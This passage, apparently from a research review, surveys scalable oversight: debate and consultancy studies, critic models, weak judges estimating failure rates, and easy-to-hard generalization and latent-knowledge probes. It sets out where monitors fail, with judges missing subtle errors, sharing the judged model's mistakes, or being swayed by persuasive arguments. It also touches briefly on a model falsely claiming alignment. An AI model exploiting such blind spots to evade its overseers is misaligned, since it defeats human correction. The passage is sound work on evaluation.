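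A rough calculation shows that deferring could explain the whole gain on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. Now suppose that this person stops guessing and takes the assistant's answer instead, and that the assistant is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too. The score becomes

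$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 75.6\%,$$

almost exactly the measured 75.4%, without anyone correcting the assistant once. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the measured 76.8%, so participants may have done some real checking there.

Deferring works only while people know things the model does not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and today's models are far stronger than the 2022 assistant.

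Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before talking with the model to 71% afterward. They would have scored 75% by always taking the model's direct answer.

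The published counts also allow an estimate of sensitivity, which few of these studies report. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they agreed with about 82% of the model's correct answers.

Even 37.5% overstates how well participants detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or learned nothing useful from the model. That leaves 40 cases, 21% of the wrong answers, in which questioning the model exposed a contradiction or helped the participant work out the answer.

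### When evaluators expect the system to be right

On average, the conversations made participants more inclined to believe the model's direct answer, even when it was wrong. The average shift would move someone who started with 50% confidence in that answer to 82% when it was right and to 69% when it was wrong.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They were significantly more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the arguments improved it. Average accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement on the model's errors.

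In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each reviewed 48 answers written by GPT-4, of which 75% were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half of the freelancers received a list of research questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did their own research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%.

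The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. When participants found support for one claim in GPT-4's explanation, they may have become more confident in its conclusion too.

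This is a serious problem for certification because reviewers normally see the output they are judging and know that the system is capable. Recchia and colleagues describe a person checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human values. That person may be inclined to believe the claim because the model is usually right about other things and because their institution would prefer a favorable result. If only 1% of outputs were unacceptable, reviewers would have even more reason to expect the next one to be fine.

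### Debate and consultancy

Reading arguments for both answers is a simple form of *debate*, an oversight method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can follow a dispute about a question it couldn't answer alone. They often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model.

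Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Bowman also suggested a version of sandwiching in which a weaker model replaces the non-experts, and many debate experiments use this design. It can show whether a method makes up for missing ability or information, but the weaker model may not share human reviewers' biases.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used both non-experts and weaker models as judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions came from QuALITY, this time with two possible answers, and only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a tool showed the judge which quotes were genuine. In consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

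| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judges barely distinguished true from false claims in consultancy, where a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

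Human judges also had a better sense of when they might be wrong after a debate than after a consultancy. At every confidence cutoff, the verdicts above it were more accurate after debate. So debate may help judges recognize when a question is too hard for them, at least when they lack only information. But these judges knew that exactly one of the two answers was correct. Someone reviewing a single output can't assume that it or any alternative is correct.

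Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see a relevant text, but on the other tasks it gave weaker judges little or no advantage. The researchers suspect that the judge models had learned to answer questions directly but had little practice at judging debates.

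They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a model in practice. Judges were then equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. For instance, a judge might approve 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. As a test for errors, this judge has 90% specificity but only 10% sensitivity. The approved answers contain the same proportion of errors as the full set, so the judge's approval is no evidence that an answer is correct.

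When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also accepted somewhat fewer correct ones. Debate did little to improve average accuracy.

### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a form of debate that closely resembles reviewing a model's work. A strong model writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and rules the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the judge sees arguments only from the model that wrote the solution.

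The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by running test cases, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. When the strong models worked alone, between a quarter and two fifths of their solutions were wrong.

The researchers scored verdicts by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for identifying wrong solutions and the F1 score for identifying correct ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because the F1 score for wrong solutions is zero. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from adding the critic, with each model's own success rate on the tasks in brackets.

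| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

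With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

On the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. A certifier needs this kind of evidence, but the comparison somewhat favors debate. Hearing only from a solution's author makes judges more likely to approve it, so some of the improvement may come from undoing that effect.

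Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On these three pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain. The benefit seems to come from one independent check rather than a long argument.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. In the successful pairs, judges with a critic still checked the solution in at least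 78% of correct verdicts. The drop in checking hardly affected the two weaker judges' scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would not have noticed that the judges had begun to rely on the critic.

Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They advise developers to measure the critic's advantage over the judge on the outputs they plan to review. Measuring it requires correct labels for a sample of those outputs, which a developer may not have. The study also does not show how well the judges would do against a model trained to win their approval.

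### When the helper shares the judged model's errors

In the three successful pairs, the judge largely adopted the critic's verdicts, and its macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. This improved the judge's score because the critic was the better classifier. But most of the critic's errors were approvals of wrong solutions, so a judge that follows the critic will approve many of the same ones.

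Suppose a judge working alone misses 50 of 100 wrong solutions and a critic misses 30. If the judge adopts the critic's verdicts, it also misses 30. A developer could instead reject every solution that either of them objects to. If their errors were independent, 15 wrong solutions would get through. If the judge also missed all 30 that the critic missed, 30 would get through, and a developer who assumed independence when certifying the model would report half the true number.

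A critic is likely to share the mistakes of the model that wrote the solution if it is a copy of that model, because the misunderstanding that produced an error can also make it look correct. A critic from another developer may help, but Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable, even when different developers made them.

Human judges who rely on an AI assistant have the same problem. In the MMLU experiment, the assistant made the claims and was also the only tool for checking them. Resetting the conversation could expose an error the assistant made only some of the time, but not one it repeated consistently. Recchia and colleagues expect searching for contradictions to become less effective against models whose false claims are consistent with each other.

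As with a strong student, the helper's value depends on how often it catches errors the judge would miss alone, and measuring that requires correct labels.

### Questions that experts can answer

All these studies depend on a reliable source of correct answers: an exam key, test cases, readers who had time to read the whole story, or specialists in law and surgery. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard to verify that a scalable oversight method works on the tasks it is meant for, because people struggle to judge performance on them.

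Sandwiching can measure how often assisted non-experts catch faults that experts recognize, but not how often they catch faults that experts miss. If code contains a flaw that neither group notices, the experiment counts the non-experts' approval as correct. A method could therefore match expert judgment perfectly and still miss the flaws that experts miss.

Cotra replies that sandwiching lets people build trust in a method before they need it for questions beyond expert reach. Suppose a method whose tools were built without expert knowledge lets less capable people match the judgments of more capable ones, in several fields and at several levels of ability. Then there is no particular reason to expect it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

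Cotra also suggests ways to check a method after that point. Researchers could give experts and ordinary people the same assistance and compare the models each group trains. If the method works, the two models should behave similarly, because the trainers' expertise should no longer matter. But they would also behave similarly if the assistance misled both groups in the same way. Researchers could also wait for outcomes, as with stock-price predictions, though this only reveals failures that eventually become visible.

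The defenders' argument is reasonable for small steps, as long as the method's success doesn't depend on an advantage that disappears as models improve. The MMLU result may have depended on one, because participants knew some answers that the assistant did not. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate and finding backdoors in code. In that study, every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

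Researchers can look for this kind of decline while experts are still able to grade the results, by testing the same judges on increasingly capable models and harder questions. If sensitivity stays steady as the gap widens, researchers can reasonably expect the method to work somewhat beyond the tested range. That expectation isn't enough to certify a model, because certification requires knowing how many failures the judge could be missing, and nobody can count them when experts can't grade the results.

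## How far can weak verdicts replace expert labels in estimating a failure rate?

As long as experts can still grade some of a model's outputs, a developer can combine a few expert labels with many verdicts from a weaker judge. The verdicts provide a large sample, and the expert labels show how reliable the verdicts are. This saves little expert work, especially when failures are rare.

### When the labeler finds no failures

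The earlier calculation for outputs without a failure has a simple general form. For $n$ independent outputs, the 95% bound $p$ on the failure rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 outputs if a perfect labeler finds no failures, and about 4,700 if it finds one.

Suppose the labeler has sensitivity $s$ and raises no false alarms. It flags each output with probability $s\,p$, so the bound becomes $3/(s\,n)$. With a sensitivity of 0.6, getting the bound down to 0.1% requires 5,000 outputs with no flags. Real labelers raise false alarms, but experts can check the flagged outputs and clear the acceptable ones. A labeler with 90% specificity would flag about 500 of 5,000 acceptable outputs, so experts would check those instead of 3,000.

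This saving depends on knowing the sensitivity. Suppose the labeler flags 60 of 100 known failures. Its sensitivity is then at least 0.497, at 97.5% confidence. For the whole argument to reach 95% confidence, the second step must also reach 97.5%, which raises the number of outputs to about 7,400. The 100 known failures must also resemble the model's real failures. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, experts would have to check about 100,000 random outputs to find 100 failures, so a developer would more likely use planted failures or those of an earlier model, which may be easier for the labeler to catch.

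Using an average sensitivity can also give the wrong bound. The earlier labeler's sensitivity drops from 70% to 20% when a newer model makes only subtle errors. If 5,000 outputs produce no confirmed failure, assuming 70% gives a bound of 0.086%, when the correct bound is 0.3%. For a kind of failure that the labeler never flags, $s$ is zero and no number of outputs gives a bound.

### Correcting the flagged rate

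When a judge flags some outputs and experts do not check every flag, the developer can correct the flagged rate for the judge's errors. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the unacceptable outputs and a share $1-c$ of the acceptable ones, so

$$\text{flagged rate} = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

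Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. When a judge with specificity 0.95 flags 6% of outputs, the true failure rate is 1.3% if the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 but 2.9% if it is 0.4, and the developer can't tell from the flags alone which is right.

Small errors in specificity matter even more. With a sensitivity of 0.8, raising the specificity from 0.95 to 0.96 doubles the estimate to 2.6%, and lowering it to 0.94 reduces the estimate to zero. Specificity is at least easier to measure. If the failure rate is 1.3%, a random sample of 1,000 expert labels contains about 987 acceptable outputs for estimating specificity, but only 13 unacceptable ones for estimating sensitivity.

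The denominator, $s + c - 1$, is called *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags acceptable and unacceptable outputs equally often. Dividing by a small index magnifies every error in the other numbers.

The hypothesis test by Feng and colleagues allows for this uncertainty by using a lower cutoff for the flagged rate when the judge's error rates are less certain. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 2%. A judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95 would flag 6.5% of the outputs of a model exactly at that limit. If the developer knew both error rates exactly and had 10,000 verdicts, a model would pass with a flagged rate below about 6.1%. If the error rates were estimated from 1,000 expert labels that include 15 failures, the cutoff would fall to about 5.3%. With this cutoff, a model with a true failure rate of 1.33%, and so a flagged rate of about 6%, would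 pass about 16% of the time. It would pass roughly 40% of the time if the developer ignored the judge and tested the 1,000 expert labels directly.

Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which adding the judge makes their test more likely to certify a good model. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is accurate enough when the tolerated failure rate is 25% and the true rate is 20%. When the tolerated rate is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.8%. They warn that the formula's approximations may be less precise for rare failures, but the gap between the two cases is large.

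### Debiasing many verdicts with a few expert labels

Another method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Experts label a random sample of the outputs that the judge has already labeled. The developer starts from the failure rate in the experts' sample and adjusts it if the judge flagged that sample more or less often than outputs in general:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' rate} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged rate overall} - \text{flagged rate in the sample}).$$

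Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of 100,000 outputs. Experts label 1,000 of them and find 1.3% unacceptable, while the judge flagged 5.5% of the same 1,000. The sample seems to have a slightly lower failure rate than the full set, so the estimate adds the 0.5-point difference in flag rates, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the experts' 1.3%. A weight of 1 gives 1.8%, but this relies too heavily on the judge, since most of its flags are false alarms. For a judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95, a weight of about 0.17 gives the most precise estimate, which is 1.4%.

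This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, because the judge's verdicts contribute zero to the adjustment on average. The estimate also accounts for kinds of failure the judge can't detect, as long as the experts recognize them, because those failures appear in the experts' sample at their usual rate.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half

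In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a judge that is wrong at least as often as the model fails, but right at least half of the time. They show that with such a judge, no unbiased method of estimating the failure rate can save more than half of the expert labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

To see why, suppose the judge supplies unlimited verdicts, so the developer knows exactly what share $f$ of outputs it flags. Experts still have to find out what share $g_1$ of the flagged outputs and what share $g_0$ of the passed outputs are unacceptable. The failure rate is $r = f g_1 + (1-f)g_0$. With $n$ expert labels on random outputs, the variance of the best estimate is about

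$$\frac{f\,g_1(1-g_1) + (1-f)\,g_0(1-g_0)}{n},$$

compared with $r(1-r)/n$ for the expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method does better, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of such estimates.

The judge is wrong when it flags an acceptable output or passes an unacceptable one, so its error rate is $f(1-g_1) + (1-f)g_0$. If this is at least $r$, then $1-g_1 \ge g_1$, which means that at most half of the judge's flags are correct. At most half of the passed outputs can be unacceptable, because otherwise the judge would be wrong more than half of the time. And for any share $g$ of at most one half, $g(1-g) \ge g/2$. The numerator is therefore at least $r/2$, which is more than half of $r(1-r)$. The number of expert labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the numerator, so the judge cannot save more than half of them. (Dorner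 and colleagues prove this step with calculus, by maximizing over the judge's possible error rates.)

A judge comes close to the limit if failures are rare and it catches all of them while raising one false alarm per failure. Most judges fall far short of this. When the judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95 flags 6% of cases, only 18% of its flags are correct, and the saving is 13%.

### What the theorem assumes

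Dorner and colleagues describe the limit as applying when the judge is no more accurate than the model. This description fits tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. If checking is much easier, as when the judge can run a program's tests, a less capable judge can make fewer mistakes than the model, in which case the limit does not apply. But when failures are rare, the limit may apply even to a very capable judge. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, the theorem covers every judge that is wrong on more than one output in a thousand.

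The theorem also assumes that the developer has no outside knowledge of the judge's error rates. The earlier calculation with 5,000 outputs needed 500 expert labels instead of 3,000 because it assumed the sensitivity was known.

Finally, experts must label a uniformly random sample. A developer can do better by sending them more of the flagged outputs, where the correct label is less certain. For the judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95, the standard formula for dividing a sample between two groups gives about 31% of the expert labels to the flagged 6% of outputs, which saves about 60% of the labels. But the developer needs a rough idea of how many failures the judge misses to choose that division. If the judge misses more than expected, the passed outputs get too few expert labels and the estimate is less precise than planned.

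### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in expert labels on existing benchmarks, using leading models of 2024 as judges. On MMLU's exam questions, the saving exceeded half only when the judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. In all other pairings it was less than half, and often much less, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it evaluated. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot replies was better, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below half even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

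With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts always saved more expert labels, but the saving remained below half when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 or slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. Dorner and colleagues also calculated the saving separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving was below half in every subject.

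### Judges with bounded errors

A developer who accepts a little bias can replace somewhat more of the expert labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, choosing the values that make the expert labels and the judge's verdicts most likely. It considers only judge error rates within a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. This restriction makes the estimate less noisy when expert labels are scarce, but biases it if the true error rates lie outside the range.

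On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more expert labels. Handling outputs separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30% when there were few expert labels.

Their theory also shows that if the developer knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, verdicts would keep adding information without limit. For the judge with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95, 100,000 verdicts would give as much information as about 13,000 expert labels. If the assumed error rates are wrong, however, more verdicts only make the developer more confident in a biased estimate. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

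A certificate needs an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the most likely value, so a certifier would have to calculate it from the judge's lowest plausible sensitivity and highest plausible specificity. Suppose the judge flags 6% of outputs, its sensitivity is between 0.4 and 0.8, and its specificity is between 0.94 and 0.96. The true failure rate could then be anything from zero to 5.6%.

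### When a new model changes the judge's errors

A developer would need far fewer expert labels if it could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for later models. Fiedler tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Fiedler applied one set of judge error rates to both models, the corrected results put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers, with Youden's indices of 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

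*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that judges miss more failures as the judged system improves. The study used 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model fix software. Each submission used a particular model and settings. The judges saw 250 real software issues and the proposed fixes. Automated tests, which the judges did not see, determined whether each fix worked.

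| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median submission | Range across submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% |

The same judge can therefore have a sensitivity above 90% for one submission and below 10% for another. Li found that, on the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the submissions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The pattern was at least as strong in eight submissions that used a different agent program, OpenHands.

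Tests can wrongly reject a good patch, which would make a judge look too lenient. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample with access to the maintainers' fixes. It disputed 23% of the test failures where most judges had accepted the patch, but these disputes were no more common for stronger submissions, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend. The data do not show why stronger submissions' failures are harder to catch. Li tested one possible cause by showing judges the agent's closing message along with the patch, but this did not make them measurably more likely to accept failed patches.

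Li also compared 20 pairs of older and newer submissions. The judges' uncorrected verdicts misstated the difference in success rates by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer submission's score with the judge's error rates on the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. Part of the increase comes from dividing noisy numbers by a small Youden's index. The correction increased the error by a factor of 1.7 in simulations where the judge's error rates stayed the same, compared with 5.2 in the real comparisons.

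Reusing a judge's old sensitivity tends to underestimate the new model's failure rate, which is the dangerous direction for a certificate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs from both models, but its sensitivity is 0.8 for the old model and 0.4 for the new one. If it flags 6% of the new model's outputs, a developer using the old sensitivity will estimate a failure rate of 1.3% when the true rate is 2.9%. Rechecking the judge on a fixed set of old outputs would not reveal the problem, because the judge has not changed.

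New labels for both versions solve this, but the judge's verdicts then add little precision. With correct labels for both versions on 80 issues, Li's best use of the verdicts narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by about 5%. Favoring issues where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed, when choosing which to label, did not narrow it further.

### What a weaker judge can still certify

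A weaker judge can support the claim that a model is *not* safe enough, even if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. Suppose the judge screens 10,000 random outputs and experts confirm that 50 of those it flags are failures. The model's failure rate is then at least about 0.4% at 95% confidence, and any failures the judge missed can only make the true rate higher.

Showing that the failure rate is low requires evidence about the outputs that the judge passed. Suppose the developer blocks every flagged output and wants to certify that fewer than 0.1% of the rest are unacceptable. Without assumptions about the judge's sensitivity, experts would need to check about 3,000 of the passed outputs and find no failures, which is the same number they would need without a judge. Blocking the flagged outputs may well make the released ones safer and the test easier to pass.

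### Can a strong student do better as the judge?

A strong student can exceed the factor-of-two limit only if it makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and show that a judge making $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, for some $\epsilon$ below 1, can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of $2/\epsilon$. For a tenfold reduction, the student could make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model, which is 0.2% of outputs if the model fails on 1%.

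The earlier hypothetical student with a PGR of 0.97 is far from this. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 94.55%, so it is wrong on 5.45% of outputs. It would save about 13% of the expert labels for a model that fails 1% of the time and 1.5% for one that fails 0.1% of the time, and nearly all of its flags would be false alarms.

A student whose mistakes overlap with the model's would do worse. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that answers two-choice questions and flags the model whenever their answers differ. If the model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge gives the same wrong answer on every question the model gets wrong, so it flags none of the model's errors. Such a judge can save at most a ninth of the expert labels. It would also rank such models in reverse order, because it flags as an error each extra question that a better model gets right. A strong student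 that judges a newer version of itself could come close to this, and the developer would need expert labels on the newer version's failures to find out.

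## Can correct labels on easy cases, or the model's own knowledge, fill the gap?

Weak labels do the most harm on hard cases, because the labeler is often wrong there and the student can learn its mistakes. A developer could instead train only on cases the labeler judges correctly and hope that the student applies the same standard to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Another approach is to look inside the strong model for a signal that tracks whether a statement is true, which may require no labels.

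### Training only on easy cases

Chess puzzles suit this kind of test because each has a difficulty rating based on which human players solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, using rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. This made the models better on average across all test puzzles, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

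All the labels in this test were correct, so wrong labels cannot explain the failure. A tester who looked only at the average, or only at puzzles up to 1500, would have concluded that training on easy puzzles worked.

The language tasks had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each example by the smallest model that reliably got it right. They then trained on equal numbers of correctly labeled examples up to a chosen difficulty. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well with easy ones alone. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4 rated the difficulty instead, and training on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples worked very well. But they warn that errors in these ratings may have made the result look better than it was.

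Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested models only on hard questions and calculated the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Unlike PGR, SGR uses the strong model's accuracy before training as its baseline. The questions covered school and college science, arithmetic word problems and general knowledge. "Easy" meant, for example, a lower school grade or fewer reasoning steps. With Llama 2 70B, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, often with only about ten easy examples in the prompt. Ten or so examples can hardly teach a model college physics, so they probably brought out knowledge it already had.

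The study also supports discarding hard cases when their labels are poor. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabeled some of the training questions, making the error rate twice as high for college questions as for high-school ones. Once the rates reached 20% for college questions and 10% for high-school ones, training on the high-school questions gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did.

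The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the hard test questions during pretraining. People had already labeled all the questions reliably, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer.

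### Easy for whom?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models perform, using results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns an ability $\theta$ to each model and a difficulty $\beta$ to each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

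$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance on one that is two units easier. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained on one group at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most on neighboring groups and less on those further away. On distant groups, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one.

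Human ratings of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with these model-based ones. On one set of math problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models, but on another it was −0.08. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. If many questions that are hard for people are fairly easy for models, moving from human-easy to human-hard questions is a smaller step for the model than it appears.

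A human labeler can only select cases that are easy for people, so the more optimistic study is closer to what a developer would do. But the faults that are most important to rule out may be hard for both people and the model, and the chess result suggests that labels on easy cases help least with those.

The approach also assumes that the labeler knows which cases it judges correctly, but a labeler can find a case easy and still get it wrong. In the sandwiching experiment with exam questions, the group had maximum confidence in most of its wrong answers. A developer who kept only the confident labels would have trained on those mistakes.

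### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a way to look for truth inside a model without labels. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", the version with "No" is true.
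2. Run both versions through the model and record its *activations*, the numbers that represent the text inside the network.
3. Subtract the average activations of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the answer word itself.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true.

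If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" version, the probe minimizes the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the two probabilities is small. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" version of the arithmetic question 0.1 and the "No" version 0.8. The loss is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. To get the final answer, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.15.

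Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one. In their evaluation, the researchers chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires correct labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the same models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In a further test, putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still contained the right answers when the outputs were less reliable. The model may not have been imitating the wrong answers, though, because a series of correctly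 answered questions had a similar effect.

The larger problem for certification is that properties other than truth also satisfy the loss. A reviewer who would accept "Yes" would normally reject "No", so a probe that predicts the reviewer's verdict is just as consistent as one that tracks the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues also note that CCS works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. If a model writes a security flaw because it doesn't recognize the flaw, its activations contain no signal that the code is flawed. Methods like CCS therefore cannot catch honest errors that the strong model would also miss as a judge.

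### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a similar idea to labels instead of activations. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a math problem as correct. The developer then trains the model on these labels. (EM Posterior, one of the methods Claude agents found in 2026, also starts from the strong model's own judgments.)

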